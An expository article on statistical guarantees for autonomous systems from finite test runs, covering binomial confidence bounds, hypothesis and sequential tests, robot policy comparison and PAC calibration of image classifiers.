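# Statistical guarantees for autonomous systems from a finite number of test runs: confidence intervals, hypothesis tests and conformal inference

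## What a sampled trajectory can show about an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each move, such as a delivery drone or a self-driving car. Verification means establishing that the machine meets a stated requirement, such as keeping clear of obstacles. Ideally, an engineer would prove this from the equations that govern the machine. Such analysis is generally infeasible for complex systems with random inputs or disturbances (Agha and Palmskog, 2018, *A survey of statistical model checking*), and a neural network in the control loop makes it harder still. The engineer can still run the system many times, record how each run ends, and use statistics to bound how often it will fail. The bound has a small, stated chance of being wrong, and it applies only to conditions like those of the tests.

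### A system as a distribution over trajectories

Suppose a small drone uses a camera to navigate cluttered rooms. A run, which robotics papers often call a "rollout", is one complete 20-second flight from a starting position. Each run yields a trajectory, the sequence of states the drone passes through. If the flight log records ten states a second, a trajectory has 201 states, including the initial state, each with a position, a velocity and any other relevant variables. Runs differ because the furniture is arranged differently, the air moves and the camera adds noise.

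*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) represents all this variation as an unknown probability distribution D over trajectories, so that each run is one random draw X = (X(0), X(1), ...) from D. The trajectories may follow an update rule, X(t+1) = f(X(t), w(t)), where f is the dynamics and w(t) is a random disturbance, but nobody needs to know f. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) starts instead with a distribution over parameters, such as sensor errors, and a deterministic simulator that turns each parameter value into one trajectory. Together, these also give a distribution over trajectories. In both cases, D depends on the whole test set-up, including the mix of rooms and the strength of the wind as well as the flight software, so a team that changes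 the rooms changes D even if the drone is the same.

A specification is a precise requirement that a trajectory either satisfies or violates. In the drone example, the specification is to stay at least 0.5 m from every obstacle for 20 seconds. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. This is stricter than everyday usage in that a drone fails if it passes 0.45 m from a chair, even without touching it. It is also looser, because a crash in the 21st second doesn't count as a failure if the drone kept its distance until then.

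Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. STL formulas combine inequalities about the state at one moment using "not", "and", and temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, the drone's specification is "always, from 0 to 20 s, d(t) ≥ 0.5". Lindemann and colleagues use only formulas whose intervals are all bounded, because a finite trajectory is then enough to determine whether the formula holds, whereas no finite flight could confirm that a drone will never come too close to an obstacle.

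STL also supplies a robustness value, a number that says by how much a trajectory satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the specification. Fan and colleagues give the rules for computing it. For a single inequality at a single moment the value is the margin, here d(t) − 0.5. "Always" takes the minimum of the margins over the interval, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" flips the sign. The robustness value of a flight is therefore

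ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of d(t) − 0.5.

A flight whose closest approach to an obstacle is 0.8 m scores 0.3, and one whose closest approach is 0.4 m scores −0.1, even if it spent the other nineteen seconds in open space. If the team also requires the drone to come within 1 m of its landing pad at some time, the score for that requirement is the maximum over time of 1 minus the distance to the pad, and the score for the whole specification is the lower of the two. Both margins here are in metres. If one were in metres and the other in metres per second, the size of ρ would depend on how the engineer scaled them, but its sign would not.

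### Why the run is the sample

Two hundred flights with 201 recorded states each produce 40,200 states, but these should not be treated as 40,200 independent pieces of evidence. Most statistical bounds assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. States within a flight do not meet that condition. At 8.1 seconds the drone is a few centimetres from where it was at 8.0 seconds, so one close pass produces several bad states in a row.

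The remedy is to count each flight once. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) does this when training a neural network to predict the failures of a drone and a robot arm. It defines the error over the whole run, so each trajectory gives one data point. These data points are i.i.d. because each run takes place in an environment drawn independently of the others, even though the states along each trajectory are not i.i.d.

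Every flight needs its own random draw of the room, the wind and the starting point. Suppose a team furnishes 20 rooms at random and flies ten times in each. Two flights in the same room share its furniture, so if one gets through a narrow doorway, the other probably will too. The 200 flights may therefore provide little more evidence about rooms in general than 20 flights in separate rooms would.

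Some methods require only that samples be exchangeable, not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines samples as exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Informally, the same results are equally likely in any order. Samples that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable samples need not be i.i.d. For example, test scenarios drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable but not independent.

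Suppose a test centre has ten obstacle courses, and a drone would violate its specification on exactly two of them. An engineer picks two different courses at random and flies the drone on one after the other. The chance of a violation on the first flight is 2/10. The chance on the second is 1/9 if the first flight was a violation and 2/9 if it was not, so the outcomes are dependent and therefore not i.i.d. Their order still doesn't affect the probability, because a violation followed by a success has probability 2/10 × 8/9 = 8/45, and a success followed by a violation has probability 8/10 × 2/9 = 8/45. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) explains that, in general, drawing case A and then case B from a pool of N cases has probability 1/N × 1/(N − 1), as does drawing B and then A. The two outcomes would have been i.i.d.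 if the engineer had returned each course to the pool before the next pick.

Exchangeability can also arise without a pool. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the test day is windy or calm, and all flights, including the one the team wants to predict, take place on that day. Early violations suggest wind and so make later ones more likely, which means the flights are not independent. They are still exchangeable because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. A guarantee based on this covers another flight on the same day, but not one on another day, when the weather may differ. If the battery weakens from flight to flight, the flights are no longer exchangeable, because late flights differ from early ones.

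The available tools depend on this distinction. Conformal inference is a family of methods that bound a new outcome by ranking it among past ones. It was invented for exchangeable data (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). A binomial confidence interval, which is calculated from the number of violations, needs independent runs.

### Failure probability and confidence level

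Suppose now that the team has flown the drone 200 times, each time with a room, a wind setting and a starting point drawn independently from the same distribution. Three runs violated the specification and 197 satisfied it. The log also holds one robustness value per run. The ten lowest, in metres, are −0.22, −0.11, −0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, and the other 190 are higher. (The figures are invented.)

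The failure probability, p, is the fixed but unknown chance that a new run drawn from D violates the specification. The observed rate, 3/200 or 1.5%, is an estimate of p, and another 200 flights might well produce one violation or six. A drone with a true failure probability of 3%, twice the observed rate, would show three violations or fewer in about 15% of sets of 200 flights, so a team that treated 1.5% as the true value could be badly wrong by chance alone.

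The bound therefore needs a second number, the confidence level, which is the share of repeated data collections in which the procedure's bound would be correct. In the claim "the failure probability is at most b, with 95% confidence", b limits the probability that a future run fails, and the 95% describes the reliability of the method that produced b. If a thousand teams each flew 200 independent runs and computed a bound by the same rule, about 950 or more of the bounds would be at or above the true failure probability p. The other teams would have seen unusually few failures, and they couldn't tell this from their own logs. Any one team's bound is either right or wrong. Asking for 99% confidence from the same 200 flights raises b, and to lower it again the team needs more flights with few enough failures.

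A team often needs several bounds to hold at once. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent (the union bound). Five bounds at 99% confidence each will therefore all hold with at least 95% confidence.

The count of violations uses only the signs of the robustness values, so a flight that cleared every obstacle by 0.03 m more than required counts the same as one that never came near anything. This count is enough for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which turns 3 violations in 200 runs into a bound on p. Ranking the robustness values can show how low the robustness of the next run is likely to be.

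### What "black-box" assumes

Methods of this kind treat the system as a black box, so the engineer needs no equations of motion and no access to the weights of the neural network. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) requires only that the system can be run to produce sample executions that follow the distribution it defines.

"Black-box" is also used in a narrower sense, for a system known only through a fixed set of recorded runs to which nobody can add. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* deals with that case. A team that can fly on demand can choose an error probability first and then fly as many times as that requires, while a team with only an old flight log has to accept whatever bound the log supports.

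The larger assumption is that the sampled runs follow the distribution the drone will meet in use. Legay and Delahaye warn that sampling does not work for systems that mix chance with nondeterminism, meaning choices that have no probability attached. Whether a bystander steps in front of the drone is such a choice until somebody assigns odds to it, and the resulting bound is then only as good as those odds. Similarly, runs from a simulator follow the simulator's distribution, and any difference between that distribution and the one in real flight is called a distribution shift.

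Not every collection of runs is a sample from D. Much safety testing is a search for failures, in which an optimiser adjusts the disturbances to push the system towards violating the specification. The optimiser often uses robustness as its guide, which the Stanford AI Lab describes as a measure of how close a trajectory is to a violation. Such a search can find a dangerous flaw far sooner than random flights would. But if it finds 40 violations in 200 runs, the 20% cannot be used to estimate p, because the optimiser selected the runs instead of drawing them at random from D.

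### From statistical model checking to the three methods

The approach grew out of model checking, in which an algorithm examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model. For systems with randomness, numerical versions compute the probability of satisfying the specification, but Legay and Delahaye observe that these work only for systems with special structure and need a lot of time and memory. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling*, replaced the exhaustive computation with simulation and hypothesis testing. The user sets two parameters that bound the probability of a wrong answer, and can start with loose values and tighten them as more simulations are run. Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical model checking*, date the field to 2002. They distinguish its qualitative question, whether the probability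 of satisfying the specification reaches a given threshold, from its quantitative question, what that probability is.

In this scheme each simulation becomes a 1 if it satisfies the specification and a 0 if it does not, so the drone's log becomes 197 ones and three zeros. Legay and Delahaye acknowledge that the answer is only probably right, that high accuracy requires a very large number of runs, and that when a system's true probability of satisfying the specification is close to the threshold, it is hard to tell whether it is above or below it.

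Three later works apply the idea to machines with learned components, and each samples something different. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, sample labelled examples, such as camera images marked with whether a given action is safe, and put Clopper-Pearson intervals around the classifier's accuracy. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set, the examples they hold back from training to compute the intervals. It assumes that the images the robot sees in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

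*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) treats each environment as one sample. Each run yields a single cost between 0 and 1, which for a drone could reflect how close it came to an obstacle. The robot trains on one set of environments and encounters a second in deployment, which may come from a different distribution. The paper uses hypothesis tests to judge whether the robot has started to do worse. Both sets of environments are random, and so is the control policy, which is drawn from a distribution that training produces.

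In their 2023 paper, Lindemann and colleagues treat each whole state trajectory as one sample. They apply conformal inference to an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car to predict a violation while a run is still under way. The probability they state is averaged over both the calibration trajectories they happened to collect and the new trajectory they want to predict, a guarantee called marginal coverage.

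## Bounding and testing a failure rate from independent runs

If each flight counts only as a pass or a failure, the drone team has three failures in 200 independent flights. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, point out that certifying the safety of a dynamical system often reduces to estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event from repeated trials, which is an old statistical problem.

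If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the number of failures K in n runs follows the binomial distribution,

P_p(K = j) = C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. The probability is over the draw of the n test runs.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The team knows K = 3 and wants to know which values of p are too high to believe. It can take each candidate value in turn and calculate how often such a drone would do as well as this one did. A drone that fails 10% of the time would show three violations or fewer in about one set of 200 flights in 700,000, so 10% is not credible. A drone that fails 2% of the time would do so in 43% of sets, so 2% is entirely credible. The probability P_p(K ≤ 3) falls steadily as p rises, and the team can therefore look for the single value b at which it equals a chosen error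 probability δ:

P_b(K ≤ k) = δ.

With k = 3, n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the solution is b ≈ 3.8%, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3.8%, about two and a half times the observed rate.

The 95% confidence is justified because the bound is too low only when the team observes a count k so small that P_p(K ≤ k) is below δ at the true p. Together, such counts have a probability below δ. This holds for every p, so the team needs no prior opinion about how good the drone is.

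Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, sought two limits that enclose the true proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and supplied charts for reading off the limits and planning the sample size. Their interval allots half of δ to each end. For the drone, the 95% interval runs from 0.31% to 4.3%. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so the team can allot the whole 5% to it, which makes the one-sided bound lower than 4.3%.

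Software usually computes the bound from the Beta distribution. To see the connection, imagine that each run draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and fails if the number is at most p. There are k failures or fewer exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is greater than p. That number follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so

b = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

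For the drone, this is the 95% quantile of Beta(4, 197). The two-sided interval, in the form Park and colleagues use for classifier accuracy, runs from the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) to the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

Statisticians call this interval "exact", which is a little misleading. Coppola and Mazo use the clearer phrase "conservatively valid", meaning that the interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. The actual probability can be much higher because the number of failures must be a whole number. With 59 runs, for example, the lowest possible 95% upper bound is 4.95%, which results when no run fails. If the true failure probability is 4%, the bound is therefore always above it.

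Approximate intervals are narrower, but their coverage can drop below the stated level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for that reason. The paper also notes that the binomial distribution is unusual among statistical models because people can often be sure it describes their data accurately. For test flights, that certainty requires independent runs, and an exact interval calculated from dependent runs is not guaranteed to have its stated coverage.

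### What a clean record proves

If no run fails, P_b(K ≤ 0) is simply (1 − b)^n, and the equation has a solution that fits on one line:

b = 1 − δ^(1/n).

After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 clean runs, and supporting 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires about ten times as many runs, so a claim of at most one failure in a million needs about three million clean runs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% has a much smaller effect, increasing the requirement at the 1% limit from 299 runs to 459.

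A test plan can allow for failures and still support the 1% limit, but it needs more runs. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs, and one that allows three needs 773. The drone team's 200 flights were too few to support a 1% claim, since even with no failures the bound would have been 1.5%.

### Hoeffding's inequality

A second route to a bound avoids the binomial formula. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any n independent values between 0 and 1 that share a mean p. It limits the probability that the observed average p̂ falls short of p by t or more:

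P(p̂ ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof multiplies the shortfall by a positive number λ, takes the exponential, and applies Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k). Because each value lies between 0 and 1, it contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8) to the mean of that exponential. The resulting bound is exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, and substituting this value gives the result.

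Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t yields the upper bound

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For the drone the square root is 0.087, so the bound is 1.5% + 8.7% = 10.2%, against 3.8% from Clopper-Pearson. Both are valid at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound is looser because the limit exp(λ²/8) must hold for values that vary as widely as possible, like the results of a fair coin, whereas results vary little when failures are rare. The looseness is worst for very safe systems. Supporting a 1% limit takes 14,979 runs without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, but only 299 using the binomial calculation.

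It is useful when each run yields a score rather than a pass or fail, such as the cost between 0 and 1 that Farid and colleagues assign to a run, because the binomial formula does not apply to such scores. There is no good reason to use it on a plain count of failures.

### Testing against a limit

Often the limit comes first. Suppose a customer will accept the drone only if it fails less than 5% of the time. The team then sets up a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, the one that the data must overturn, is "the failure rate is at least 5%". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one, calculated at the rate within the null hypothesis that makes such a result most likely. That rate is 5% itself, since any higher rate makes a low count less likely. For three failures in 200 runs,

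P_0.05(K ≤ 3) ≈ 0.009.

The p-value is below the chosen error probability of 0.05, so we reject the null hypothesis and the drone passes. Against the stricter limit of 3%, the p-value is about 0.15, so the drone does not pass.

The test uses the same calculation as the confidence bound, but it fixes the rate and calculates the tail probability instead of fixing the tail probability at 0.05 and solving for the rate. The drone passes every limit above 3.8% and none below it, so the bound gives the result of every such test, including tests against limits chosen after the flights. A failed test at 3% does not show that the drone fails at least 3% of the time, since a rate of 2% is also compatible with the log.

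A Type I error is passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit, and a Type II error is not passing a system whose failure rate is below it. The power of the test is the probability of passing a system whose failure rate is below the limit, and it depends on what that failure rate is.

The cheapest test at the 5% limit is 59 runs with no failures, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. It protects the customer well and the manufacturer badly. A system that fails only 1% of the time gets through 59 runs without a failure with probability 0.99^59, or about 55%. Nearly half of all attempts to certify such a system would end without a pass. More runs, with some failures allowed, improve the odds. Each plan below keeps the Type I error at the 5% limit to 5% or less:

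| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

Many of the systems that pass a test can be bad even when its Type I error is small. Suppose a company puts 100 designs through the 59-run test, and 90 of them fail 5% of the time while ten fail 1% of the time. About four of the bad designs will pass, and five or six of the good ones, so more than 40% of the certified designs are bad. The test limits the chance that a bad design passes to 5%, but the chance that a certified design is bad also depends on what share of the submitted designs are bad.

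### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the team fixed the number of runs before it saw any results. A team would break this assumption if it planned 59 flights, saw one fail, and flew another 34 so that it could use the plan for 93 runs, which allows one failure. It would do so again if it moved on to 124 runs after a second failure.

A drone that fails 5% of the time would pass any single plan in the table at most 5% of the time. If the team keeps extending the test to the next plan until the drone passes, its chance of passing rises to about 7.5% by the second plan and about 12% by the fifth. This happens because the team extends the test only when the drone has not yet passed, so each extension can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. With unlimited extensions, the drone would eventually pass with certainty.

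In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out that running a robot until enough favourable outcomes appear violates the assumptions behind their bounds. They advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in simulation in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. They repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample test for comparing two success rates, as results came in, and its false positive rate rose above the 5% that it guarantees when used once.

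Some early stops are harmless. A team on the 59-run plan can stop at the first failure, since the drone can no longer pass. A team that wants several looks at the data can plan them in advance and use the union bound to divide the error probability among them, for example by allowing each of five looks 1%. The drone then needs 90 clean runs instead of 59 to pass at the first look.

### Wald's sequential test

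A test designed for results that arrive one at a time can do better. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan that collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The investigator chooses two values of the unknown rate and an acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each. For the drone, let the two rates be 5% (unacceptable) and 1% (good), with a 5% risk at each.

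After every run, the team updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 1% divided by their probability if it is 5%. The ratio starts at 1. A run without a failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The team accepts the drone as soon as the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it as soon as the ratio falls to 1/19.

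Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the team can apply the rule by counting clean runs and failures. Each clean run adds 0.0412 to the total, each failure subtracts 1.609, and the team accepts the drone once the total reaches 2.944. Without failures, that takes 72 runs (2.944/0.0412, rounded up). Each failure adds about 39 clean runs to the requirement, to offset the 1.609 it subtracts. The team rejects the drone if it fails twice within the first eight runs or three times within the first 48.

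The threshold of 19 limits the error because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at a rate of 5%. The probabilities of these sequences at the 1% rate add up to at most 1, so at the 5% rate they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The excess over 5% comes from Wald's approximation. A threshold of 20 removes it but requires one more clean run.

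The outcome here depends on the order of the flights, which the team's invented log does not give. If all three violations came in the first 48 flights, the team would have rejected the drone. If at least one came later and no two fell within the first eight flights, the team would have accepted the drone after 72 to 192 flights. The order does not affect the fixed-sample bound, which is 3.8%.

The main benefit is fewer runs on average. A fixed plan with both error rates at 5% or less needs 181 runs (last row of the table). Wald's approximation gives an average of about 107 runs for a drone with a 1% failure rate and 64 for one with a 5% rate. The true averages are somewhat higher, because the approximation ignores how far the ratio jumps past a threshold. According to Snyder and colleagues, Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer runs on average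 at either of the two chosen failure rates.

The test is optimal only when the true failure rate is one of those two values. If a drone's true rate is about 2.5%, the evidence drifts towards neither threshold, so the test tends to last longer, and the drone passes roughly half the time. Acceptance therefore rules out only rates of 5% and above, with a 5% risk of error, and does not establish a failure rate of 1%. The 1% value only determines how quickly a good drone passes.

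The same ratio also allows a test with no planned end, which statisticians call anytime-valid. If the drone's failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier for the next run is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and for any higher rate it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore drop the rejection threshold, check the ratio after every flight, stop whenever it likes, and pass the drone if the ratio has reached 20. A drone that fails 5% of the time or more will still pass with a probability of at most 5%. A drone with no failures needs 73 flights to pass this test, compared with 59 when the number of flights is fixed in advance.

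### From fixed batches to sequential comparison of robot policies

Robotics laboratories mostly do far fewer test runs than this. Vincent and colleagues observe that researchers commonly evaluate policies trained by behaviour cloning on fewer than 50 runs and report only the raw success rate. A policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions, and behaviour cloning trains it to copy human demonstrations. In their 2024 work, Vincent and colleagues fix the sample size and seek the tightest possible bound from it.

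A rarely seen relative of the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to pass-or-fail results. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before inverting the tail probability. This smooths out the whole-number steps that make Clopper-Pearson conservative, so the bound achieves exactly the stated confidence. No other lower bound at that confidence has a smaller average shortfall below the true success rate. Because of the random number, two laboratories with identical results will publish slightly different bounds.

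In the hardware test, the robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with no other objects on the table. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when a second red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the other objects were not red. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%. Clopper-Pearson gives about 2.8% and 64.0% from the same counts, so the gain is modest. The gap between the observed rate and the lower bound is much larger, since 76% success over 50 runs supports a claim of only 64% at 95% confidence.

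When each run yields a continuous score, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores at once. The standard Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality does this by adding √(ln(1/δ)/2n), the same margin as in Hoeffding's bound, to the observed share of scores below every threshold. Vincent and colleagues replace this margin with an exact one that is always smaller. On the drone's log, the standard version would add 8.7 percentage points at every threshold. The team could then bound how often flights miss any robustness threshold, including one chosen after looking at the data. In exchange, the bound would be much looser at zero, the threshold that determines whether a flight meets the specification.

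Later work has turned to sequential tests of which of two policies is better. Snyder and colleagues designed STEP, a method for pass-or-fail results. The evaluator chooses an error probability and a maximum number of trials, then runs both policies in turn. The null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one. Before the first trial, a computer works through every possible pair of success counts at every stage. It marks as many as it can as stopping points while keeping the accumulated chance of a false positive within a budget that grows by an equal amount with each trial. This chance is taken over the outcomes of both policies' trials.

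STEP saves more trials when the gap between the two policies' success rates is larger. In a towel-folding task, the policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials per policy. In a task that involved placing a carrot on a plate, the rates were 68% and 76% over 100 trials each, too close for any of the methods to separate. If those were the true rates, the evaluators would have needed a budget of about 500 trials per policy. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for the full batches. Snyder and colleagues report a 32% saving as their best result, which is the saving over the weaker of the two earlier methods.

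A pass or a fail is a coarse measure when a robot can complete five steps of six. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier results only. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality again limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5%. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and pass-or-fail scores, eight wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. Betting everything, with ξ = 1, would need only five, but a single loss would wipe out the stake for good.

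The guarantee limits how often the method declares a winner when there is none. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success*, as printed, instead limits the probability that the null hypothesis is true once the method has rejected it. This is the mistake in the example of the 100 designs, though the paper's definition of a Type I error is correct.

Snyder and colleagues re-analysed existing trials of two policies on five simulated and five real tasks. Of the 2,000 simulated runs, STEP would have used 1,280 with pass-or-fail results, and N-SCORE would have used 598 with partial credit. Of the 500 runs on real robots, STEP would have used 376 and N-SCORE 286. Most of N-SCORE's improvement over STEP seems to come from the partial-credit scores, since an older anytime-valid method given the same scores needed 604 simulated runs and 260 real ones, slightly fewer than N-SCORE on real robots. The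 percentage reductions also depend on the size of the original batches, and 50 runs per policy on each real task was an arbitrary choice.

Partial credit also changes the claim, from how often a policy completes the task to how far it gets on average. A policy can score higher on average because it usually gets further through the task, yet complete it less often. A team that must certify a failure probability therefore still has to count violations, even if partial credit gives a faster answer about average progress. Comparing policies has a similar limit even with pass-or-fail results, because one policy can clearly beat another while both fail most of the time. Vincent and colleagues use this point to argue for separate bounds for each policy.

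The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of policies, from 21 pairs for seven policies to 105 for 15. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which applies the union bound again by dividing the permitted error equally among the pairs, so that each one needs stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar division, but once a pair is decided, its share of the permitted error passes to the pairs still undecided. The method also chooses the next trials based on which pairs remain undecided, and the evaluator can stop at any time with a partial ranking. The probability that the ranking contains any mistake stays below a chosen level, which was 10% in the paper's experiments.

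AnyRank's largest saving over the Bonferroni method was on four policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark of real robots, where it needed about half as many trials to rank every pair. On synthetic data with a limit of 5,000 trials per policy, ten policies took 3,259 trials instead of 5,191, and five took 1,554 instead of 1,683. The evaluator can also supply a guess at the ranking, for instance from a simulator, to decide which pairs get the most error allowance at the start. A bad guess wastes trials but doesn't invalidate the result. Even a good guess may not save many trials. In a towel-folding experiment where the simulated and real rankings agreed closely, it reduced the total from 204 to 195.

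## Deciding when a robot may trust its image classifier

During a run, a robot repeatedly takes a camera image, classifies the scene with a neural network, and must either act on the result or stop. Park and colleagues apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to this decision in two steps. They first use labelled images to bound how often the classifier is right at each level of confidence. They then use complete simulated runs to choose a stopping threshold that limits how often runs become unsafe.

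### Why the reported confidence is unreliable

A classifier usually gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Neural networks are often overconfident. Park and colleagues say this is likely because training fits the training images so closely that the confidence on them ends up near 1. They tested ResNet101, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found an average gap of 4.79 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

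Newer models can be much more overconfident or underconfident. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a confidence of about 0.999 in every answer to a set of questions about images, but only about 56% of the answers were right, an average gap of 44 points. The way the evaluators combined the probabilities of separate words may explain part of this gap. A smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was underconfident on another set of images. It got 92.2% of them right, but its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63.

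Engineers can correct a classifier's confidences after training in several ways. Temperature scaling adjusts all the confidences with a single factor fitted to held-out images, and it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet to 1.66 points. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed among held-out images of similar confidence, and it reduced the gap to 0.99 points. Neither method gives a margin of error for its estimates, and an accuracy observed on a few dozen images can be far from the true one.

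### An interval for each bin

Park and colleagues add a margin of error to histogram binning. The calibration set contains n labelled images drawn independently from a distribution D. The engineer divides the range from 0 to 1 into K bins, with the edges fixed in advance, and sorts each image into the bin that contains the network's confidence in its answer. For each bin, the engineer counts the correct answers and computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the network's accuracy, with error probability δ/K.

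Each interval is meant to contain the bin's true confidence,

c_k = P(the network is right | its confidence falls in bin k),

for a new image drawn from D. Given the number of calibration images in the bin, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with success probability c_k, so the interval needs no modification. Each interval misses its target with probability at most δ/K, and by the union bound the probability that any of the K intervals does so is at most δ. The theorem is therefore

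P(c_k lies in its interval for every bin k) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. It holds for any distribution D and any classifier, however badly calibrated. Park and colleagues call this guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Probably" refers to the 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the width of the intervals. Their printed proof contains a slip, because it bounds the probability that all the intervals are wrong at once, when the theorem needs the probability that at least one is. The union bound gives the required result.

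With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, each bin's interval has an error probability of 0.5%, or 0.25% for each end. If the network classifies all m images in a bin correctly, the lower bound is 0.0025^(1/m), which is about 98.8% for 500 images and 88.7% for 50. To reach 99%, a bin would need 597 images without a mistake.

Narrower bins group images with more similar confidences, but each bin contains fewer images and has a smaller share of δ. If the engineer split every bin in two, the 500 images might become two groups of 250, each with a lower bound of 97.4%. In the ImageNet test, Park and colleagues used 20 bins and 20,000 calibration images, and every interval contained the accuracy observed on 10,000 test images. They also used such intervals to decide when to use a fast network's prediction instead of a slow one's. This cut computation by 32% and kept the added error within a limit of 2 percentage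 points, which plain histogram binning exceeded.

### What a bin can hide

The guarantee applies to a bin as a whole. Suppose a network is right on 99% of images of open corridors and 80% of images of glass doors, but assigns both a confidence of about 0.95, so they fall in the same bin. If one image in 20 in that bin shows a glass door, the bin's true confidence is about 98%. An interval around 98% is correct for the bin, but it would mislead a robot facing a glass door, where the network is right only 80% of the time.

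Park and colleagues sort the images by confidence alone, so their bins also mix different predicted classes. A network may be more reliable when it predicts "blocked" than when it predicts "clear" with the same confidence. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) separates the images by predicted class before binning them, and proves calibration guarantees for each class. Separating the classes leaves fewer images per bin, especially for classes that the network rarely predicts.

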